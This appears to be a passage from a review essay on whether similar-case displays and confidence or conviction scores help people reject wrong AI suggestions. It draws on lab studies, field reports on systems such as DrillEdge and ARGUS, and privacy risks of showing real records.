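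Suppose the network reads a badly written 7 as a 1 and displays three similar-looking 1s. A person can see why the network made the mistake and may think the answer is almost right. Seeing the reason helps an engineer who wants to understand the network, but a reviewer has to reject the wrong answer.

Cau and Spano describe a similar danger in an earlier experiment on stock trading. When the system was confident but wrong, people relied on it more if they saw examples than if they saw rules or feature explanations.

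### Similar images for doctors

Medical experiments usually measure whether doctors reach the right diagnosis. This is more useful than a rating, but it doesn't separate accuracy gained by catching a system's mistakes from accuracy gained by copying its correct answers.

In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, nine people diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. Their average accuracy was 62.2% alone and 84.9% when they saw six similar images with diagnoses. But a majority vote among the six images was right 89% of the time, and most of the nine people could have done better by choosing the most common diagnosis. Two did beat the vote, so they must have correctly diagnosed some lesions that the majority got wrong. To find out how well the others did on those lesions, researchers would need to report their accuracy on them separately.

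Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, tested a commercial tool that finds similar lung scans. In the paper's summary, accuracy rises from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the two figures come from different patients, and in the second session the two trainee radiologists could choose whether to use the tool. When they read the same 14 scans without the tool and again six weeks later with it, their correct diagnoses rose from 10 to 13 out of 28. One trainee accounted for the whole increase, which was not statistically significant.

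The tool didn't cover healthy lungs. Four of the 28 patients in the study had no disease, but every "similar" scan retrieved for them would have suggested one. This is another instance of the missing action problem, and the retrieved cases wouldn't help a doctor notice it.

### What people do with a confidence number

A confidence number takes less effort to read than a set of cases, but people have to learn what it means. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested how well 200 participants learned this. Each watched 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI system gave its answer for which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and the participant judged whether the answer was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence was the only useful clue.

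The system was right half the time in every group, but its confidence had a different meaning in each. In the overconfident version, the best strategy was to accept answers only when confidence was above about 75%. In the reversed version, low confidence meant that the answer was probably right. Participants learned after every trial whether they had judged correctly.

| Confidence | Correct in the first 10 trials | Correct in the last 10 trials |
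|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People can correct for a number that is consistently too high or too low. Participants with the overconfident system accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. The reversed scale was much harder to correct for. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people in that group still judged no more than 60% of the answers correctly, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

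Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a short formula. If c is the system's stated confidence and v is the accuracy a person expects, then

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the system, and w is how strongly the person responds to its stated confidence. At the start, b averaged about 0.60 and w about 0.69, so a typical participant would have treated a stated confidence of 80% as about 83%, and 20% as about 41%. Using the reversed scale properly required a negative w, but many people only reached zero, which means they ignored the stated confidence.

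The conditions were unusually good for learning. The confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of them correctly, and feedback was immediate. By contrast, a doctor may wait months to find out whether a treatment worked, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

### Better-placed trust without better decisions

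People respond to displayed confidence, even when it is misleading. In the loan experiment, high confidence multiplied the odds that people agreed with the system by about 3.4, but the system was right about only two of the four high-confidence loans, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. Cau and Spano also found that people were more accurate on the high-confidence loans, after allowing for whether the system was right. With only four loans of each kind, this difference may reflect how hard the particular loans were.

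In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used confidence scores that very closely matched the system's true success rates. Seventy-two participants predicted whether other people earned more than 50,000 dollars. They practiced on 20 profiles, then judged 40 more, eight from each of five confidence levels. Half the participants saw how many times out of ten the system was right about similar people.

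Participants who saw the system's confidence relied on the system more when its confidence was above 80%, and about as much as before when it was lower. This is roughly what the designers of a confidence score hope for, but it didn't make the final decisions more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the system. They were less accurate than the system at every confidence level, and they also had trouble with the profiles that were hard for the system.

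Suppose a system is right 60% of the time when its confidence is low, and a reviewer is right 55% of the time on the same queries. If the reviewer responds to a low score by substituting her own guess, even a perfectly calibrated score can't help. She needs something the system lacks, such as a conversation with the patient or time to order another test.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed nine people the contribution of each feature instead of the system's confidence. These people trusted the system about equally at all confidence levels, as had people given no extra information. In these experiments, a single confidence number helped people adjust their trust better than an explanation from which they had to infer the uncertainty.

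Showing uncertainty can also make people like a system more. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI system's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they were shown information about uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Those are good results if the physicians skipped only the outlines that needed no attention, but neither figure measures how many bad outlines they caught.

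### Conviction scores

Neither the experiments above nor the human studies in the 2021 survey by Gates and Leake tested conviction scores. They therefore provide no evidence on whether people understand conviction or whether it helps them reject wrong suggestions.

The dot experiment gives reason for concern if high prediction conviction sometimes goes with more mistakes, because reviewers would then face something like its reversed condition. Reviewers may also need to check cases with either very low or very high conviction scores. Li and Steyvers tested only scales on which the chance of being right rises or falls throughout, so their results don't show whether people can learn to distrust both ends and accept the middle.

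A direct and fairly simple test would compare three groups of reviewers. One group could see only the suggested action, a second could also see the vote share, and a third could see a conviction score as well. Researchers would then count the wrong suggestions each group accepted and the right ones it rejected, because asking people whether they liked the score would not show whether it improved their decisions.

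### How task, expertise and error rate affect the results

Many of these experiments deliberately include far more wrong suggestions than the systems would normally make, because researchers would otherwise need a great many trials to observe enough of them.

| Experiment | Wrong suggestions in the experiment | Usual error rate of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Cau and Spano, loans | 37.5% | 17% |
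| Chen and colleagues, incomes | 37.5% | 19% |
| Chen and colleagues, biographies | 37.5% | 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues, incomes | 25% | 16% |

The error rate of the suggestions can determine whether a display appears to help. Suppose the display leads people to catch 20 more of every 100 wrong suggestions, but also to reject 5 more of every 100 right ones. If 37.5% of the suggestions are wrong, people gain 7.5 correct decisions per 100 and lose about 3. If only 5% are wrong, they gain 1 and lose almost 5. A display that looks good in a laboratory test with the higher error rate would therefore do harm at work with the lower one, if both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

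Frequent mistakes may also change how people behave. Ford and colleagues found that people trusted the network less once its error rate exceeded about 4%. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), which also tested three nearest examples, the error rate was 43%. People who see that many errors have good reason to be suspicious, while someone who has just approved 200 correct suggestions may hardly look at the next one.

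*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists with more experience trusted the system less and relied on it less. Those who were generally inclined to trust technology were more likely to follow correct advice, but also more likely to abandon a correct decision after wrong advice. Gates and colleagues suggest that experts might make better use of a contrary case than the participants in their study did. An expert is more likely to know whether the difference between two patients matters, while a student judging drinkers may see only that the two cases disagree.

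The difference in accuracy between people and the system also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on detecting deception in which people were right 51% of the time and the system 87%. Almost anything that makes people agree with such a system more often will improve their accuracy, even if they accept its right and wrong answers at the same rate. When people and the system are about equally accurate, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an improvement is better evidence that people can tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

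Explanations can also help more in some tasks than in others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and the other on judging whether a text is positive or negative. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions about deception, but the two tasks differed greatly in how much explanations could improve on unaided decisions. An explanation adds little when a person can already tell that a review is positive. A doctor facing an unfamiliar disease has much more to learn from one, but she is also less able to notice when the most similar past patient is the wrong one to follow.

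## Reports from systems in use

Reports on working systems rarely include the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted. They more often include the hours of warning, the minutes saved or the number of sites using the system. The people who write these reports have often built or sold the system.

### An oil-drilling system that showed past incidents

DrillEdge, from the Norwegian company Verdande Technology, compared live sensor data from oil wells with past drilling problems, such as a stuck pipe. *A Real-Time Decision Support System for High Cost Oil-Well Drilling Operations* (Gundersen, Sørmo and colleagues, 2012) reports that DrillEdge was monitoring about 30 drilling operations at a time and that companies had used it on more than 200 wells. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Verdande, and the other two were at the university where the research began, including Aamodt,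 who co-wrote the 1994 description of the four-step cycle.

The main display was a circular "radar" with a sector for each type of problem. Every past case that was at least 50% similar to the current situation appeared as a marker, with more similar cases closer to the centre. When an engineer clicked on a case, the screen showed an expert's description of the situation, its symptoms, what the crew had done and what they should have done, which most case bases don't include.

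DrillEdge sorted the cases by the problem they indicated but made no explicit prediction. Gundersen and colleagues say this helped them present it as a tool rather than a threat to the engineers' expertise. It also left the engineers with no single suggestion to accept or reject, which makes mistakes harder to count.

The radar had no contrary cases. Experts chose cases that had led to trouble, so an engineer couldn't see how often the same symptoms had caused none. Three stuck-pipe cases near the centre would look the same whether such symptoms led to a stuck pipe nine times in ten or once in fifty. The library was also small, starting with an average of about two cases per problem area, according to Sweetcrude Reports.

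The published tests replayed data from finished wells to people who didn't know when the problems had occurred. In the two case studies by Gundersen and colleagues, DrillEdge gave six to eight hours' warning of stuck pipes and three days' warning of a total loss of drilling fluid. In *Case-based reasoning system predicts twist-off in Louisiana well based on Mideast analog*, van Oort and Brady (2011) used cases from a Saudi well to monitor a recording from a Louisiana well whose drill string had broken twice. A Saudi case appeared on the radar at about 3 a.m., before the first break at 7:53 a.m. For the second break, a case appeared two days ahead, and a very close match followed about three hours ahead.

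A case that appears two days before an accident may be a real prediction or a false alarm that happened to come at the right time. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often cases appear on wells where nothing goes wrong. After the first break, no warnings appeared during one complete run of the drill bit, which is encouraging but far too little to establish a false-alarm rate.

Gundersen and colleagues project that cutting non-productive time on offshore rigs by 5% would save over 2.1 billion dollars a year. Their figures imply about 833 active rigs at 144,000 dollars a day each, or 44 billion dollars a year in total, so the estimate is correct only if the 5% refers to all rig time. If 30% of rig time is non-productive, cutting that part by 5% would save about 0.7 billion dollars a year.

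Several companies used DrillEdge on live wells. Shell ran it in its operations centres, and E&P Magazine describes its use at Swift Energy's drilling centre in Texas. At Baker Hughes, according to The Driller, engineers investigated the recalled cases and decided what to do before advising the rig. Oil IT Journal's *Verdande predicts mud motor failure for Hess* relays the vendor's report of successful trials. The Baker Hughes account shows that engineers there were expected to check the cases, but there appears to be no published record of how often engineers followed a misleading case or dismissed a useful one.

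### Similar patients and images in hospitals

The published figures from hospitals mostly concern the quality of the search. *A Modern Non-SQL Approach to Radiology-Centric Search Engine Design with Clinical Validation* (2020) analysed six months of queries from 49 active users of a radiology search engine, measured the engine's response time and compared its results with five hand-compiled databases. A radiologist could use such an engine to find comparable patients, but these measurements can't show whether it improved diagnosis.

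Reader studies measure doctors' diagnoses on a fixed set of images, outside their normal work. In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), four pathologists saw the five most similar slides found by a system called PathSearch. Their average accuracy rose from 51% to 81% on one task and from 85% to 91% on detecting the spread of breast cancer. On the breast cancer task, one pathologist's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. All four pathologists became more confident on both tasks, including the one whose accuracy fell.

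If similar cases led doctors to accept a wrong diagnosis in routine care, the hospital would discover this only by checking the diagnosis later. Studies that make this check and count how often such errors occur are hard to find.

### Howso's asteroid example

Public information about the use of Howso's software comes mainly from the company. In text for a 2023 conference that it sponsored, Howso says that global financial institutions, health care systems and governments already use its framework, but it doesn't name any. Howso's co-founder Mike Capps says in a statement on a US Senate website that low investment had left instance-based learning "largely relegated to niche applications".

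In a footnote to their 2025 paper, Hazard and colleagues mention a commercial data set in production that used dates in January 2655 as codes for values such as "unknown". If a system treats these codes as real dates, it will place those records more than 600 years from the others and very close to each other. Two customers could then look similar just because nobody knew either date.

The same paper shows a possible screen for reviewers. The system predicts how close the orbit of an asteroid called Hehe comes to Earth's orbit, using a NASA database with Hehe left out. The screen shows the predicted distance as a dot, with a bar for the typical error. A curve above the dot shows how likely each distance is, and a row of dots below it shows the cases used. The user can select a case to see its value and where it came from. In the example, the selected case has about 5% of the weight, and no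 case is much more influential than the rest.

The curve has two peaks, and the true distance is more likely to be near one of them than the single predicted value suggests. Seeing both peaks could be very useful to a reviewer. Suppose half of the most similar patients received 20 mg of a drug and half received 80 mg. The system would predict 50 mg with a typical error of 30 mg, but none of those patients received 50 mg. A doctor who saw the two peaks would know to look for what separates the groups.

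The error bar is easier to misread. Hehe's true distance is just outside it, which Hazard and colleagues describe as just beyond the 50th percentile of uncertainty. But the bar shows the average error, not the median. They generally assume that error sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which about 63% of errors are smaller than the average, so the end of the bar would be near the 63rd percentile.

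The screen also marks the true distance, which a reviewer with a live query wouldn't have. The example covers one asteroid and doesn't test whether the display helps anyone. This screen shows no conviction score, although another screen in the paper uses residual conviction to highlight unusual values in census records.

### Language-model agents that look up past cases

Some recent language-model agents, which plan and carry out several steps, also retrieve past cases before they act. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that stores its attempts, including failures, with their results. It learns which cases to retrieve based on how well they worked before, so it may not choose the most similar one. This memory added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points to its scores on unfamiliar types of task. The scores measure the agent's answers, not the decisions of a person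 reviewing them.

According to *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026), language-model agents use past cases mainly as examples in their prompts. The model then writes its own answer, so the retrieved case, unlike the voting cases in a nearest-neighbour system, doesn't prove where the answer came from.

Two systems from 2026 help engineers find the causes of computer failures. Meta uses the first, Diviner, which has helped engineers with several thousand incidents (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It searches summaries of past incidents and gives its agent a few matches, each with a retrieval score. The agent must treat the matches only as hypotheses, because the same symptom can have different causes. Engineers receive a proposed cause with links to evidence from the current incident and decide what to do.

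In groups whose experts had written procedures for Diviner, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter for incidents in which engineers used it. In other groups, it was 0 to 10% shorter. Ghosh and colleagues note that differences in staffing or in the incidents themselves may have contributed, and neither figure isolates the effect of retrieving past cases. Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations they scored and a useful direction in 60%. They don't report how often engineers followed a wrong lead in the rest.

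The second system, ARGUS, shows engineers both cases and a score. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) reports a test of this prototype with an industrial partner. The prototype posts a diagnosis in the engineers' chat channel, labels any evidence that came from a similar past incident, and lists the incidents it retrieved in an expandable section. It also gives a confidence label from "Very Low" to "Very High". The label depends on the share of the agent's data requests that succeeded and on how many other types of source, such as past incidents, contributed. It doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis fits the evidence.

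The researchers deliberately caused ten failures to test ARGUS. Under the published rules, seven of the diagnoses would be labelled "Very High" and three "High". The graders found all three "High" diagnoses fully correct, but only five of the seven "Very High" ones. Ten incidents are too few to show that "High" diagnoses are generally more accurate than "Very High" ones, but a reviewer who checked only the "High" diagnoses would have missed both flawed ones.

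Senja and colleagues also interviewed six on-call engineers. Two found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One worried that showing high confidence too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction". The researchers explain that the label describes the quality of the evidence, while its critics wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, cites two larger studies, one of more than 40,000 incidents and another of 100,000. Such studies compare the causes or remedies a model generates with the incident records, so they measure the model's accuracy, not that of the engineers who read its output. None of these field reports measures how often people accepted right suggestions and rejected wrong ones.

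### What an automatic threshold does to review

A system like the one in the patent can act without review when a score passes a threshold, so even a careful count of reviewers' decisions would miss many of its errors. Suppose it carries out 900 of 1,000 suggestions without review and sends the other 100 to a person. If 2% of the 900 and 20% of the 100 are wrong, reviewers would see only 20 of the 38 errors. Even if they caught all 20, the error rate would fall only from 3.8% to 1.8%.

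The threshold is still useful, since 100 suggestions chosen at random would contain only about four errors. Moving it brings diminishing returns. If 5% of the next 100 suggestions are wrong, reviewing those too would double the reviewers' work and catch at most five more errors.

The threshold also makes the system look less accurate to reviewers than it is. They see it make a mistake one time in five, although its overall rate is about one in 26, and they may start to reject good suggestions. Managers who look only at the review records may miss errors in the suggestions that reviewers don't see. If a faulty sensor raised the error rate among those suggestions from 2% to 6%, there would be 54 errors instead of 18, but the review records might look the same.

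Unseen errors can also cause new ones. If the system stores every action it carries out as a new case, every 1,000 suggestions add 18 wrong actions to the case base. These then count as support for the same mistake on similar queries, so the mistake is more likely to pass the threshold again.

To find out how many errors get through, people need to check a random sample of the suggestions that the system carried out by itself. In the example, a sample of 50 would contain on average only one of the 18 errors, so it is mainly useful for estimating the error rate. Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the rate is low. With an error rate of 2%, there is about a 36% chance of finding none in 50 suggestions, and the same result would be plausible with a rate of almost 6%. About 150 suggestions without an error are needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%.

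The people checking the sample should ideally decide on the right action before they see what the system did, because otherwise they may simply agree with it. When the right action becomes clear only later, as with many treatments, they also need to follow up the outcome.

Thresholds for displaying cases can also hide evidence. In the Louisiana test, one Saudi case stayed just below the 50% similarity it needed to appear on the radar. Van Oort and Brady explain that the Louisiana data lacked one of the measurements used to build that case. Users could change the threshold, but an engineer looking at the radar could not tell a case just below the threshold from no case.

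### The privacy cost of showing real cases

Real cases are useful to a reviewer because they happened to real people, but those people may not want their records seen by others. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that example-based explanations can breach privacy when they reveal actual records. Removing names may not be enough. Somebody who knows a neighbour's age, postcode and date of admission could enter them as a query. If the system returns an exact match, the neighbour is probably in the hospital's data, and the action stored in the case reveals the treatment.

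Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested how often explanations reveal that a person's record was in the training data. They used explanations that list the training records that most influenced a prediction, queried the model with each training record, and checked whether that record appeared in its own explanation.

| Records shown | All hospital patients | Hospital patients under about 10 | Census records |
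|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 61% | 10% |
| 5 | 63% | 100% | 21% |
| 10 | 75% | 100% | 28% |

Young children made up only 0.2% of the hospital data, or about four of the 2,000 records in each training set, so the figures for them are uncertain. Small groups were often at higher risk, but in the census data, the records of Black people appeared in their own explanations slightly less often than average. In further experiments, an attacker could reconstruct almost all of some data sets by choosing the queries carefully.

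Shokri and colleagues studied influential records in a statistical model, not the nearest cases. A nearest-case system may reveal stored records even more readily, because a query identical to a stored record returns that record unless the system leaves out exact matches.

Showing distances without the cases doesn't fully protect patients' privacy. Suppose age is the only feature. If the nearest case is at a distance of 3 from a query with age 40, and 2 from a query with age 41, the nearest patient must be 43. With more features an attacker needs more queries, but the method is similar.

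Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. They found that no type of explanation was unsafe, and no defence worked, in every setting. For instance, limiting the number of queries doesn't protect an explanation that a legitimate user has shared or lost, such as a screenshot with medical information about the five patients most similar to the present one.

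The right protection depends partly on who sees the cases. A doctor who is already allowed to open those patients' files learns little new from seeing their cases, but a loan applicant has no right to see the finances of similar applicants. A system could show the applicant a summary, such as "five of the nine most similar applicants repaid their loans". But a summary also hides the details a reviewer needs to notice a mistyped income or an important difference between two people. DrillEdge's library included cases that one client had released for others to use. Such permission is practical for a small collection of drilling incidents but much harder to obtain for the records of a million patients.
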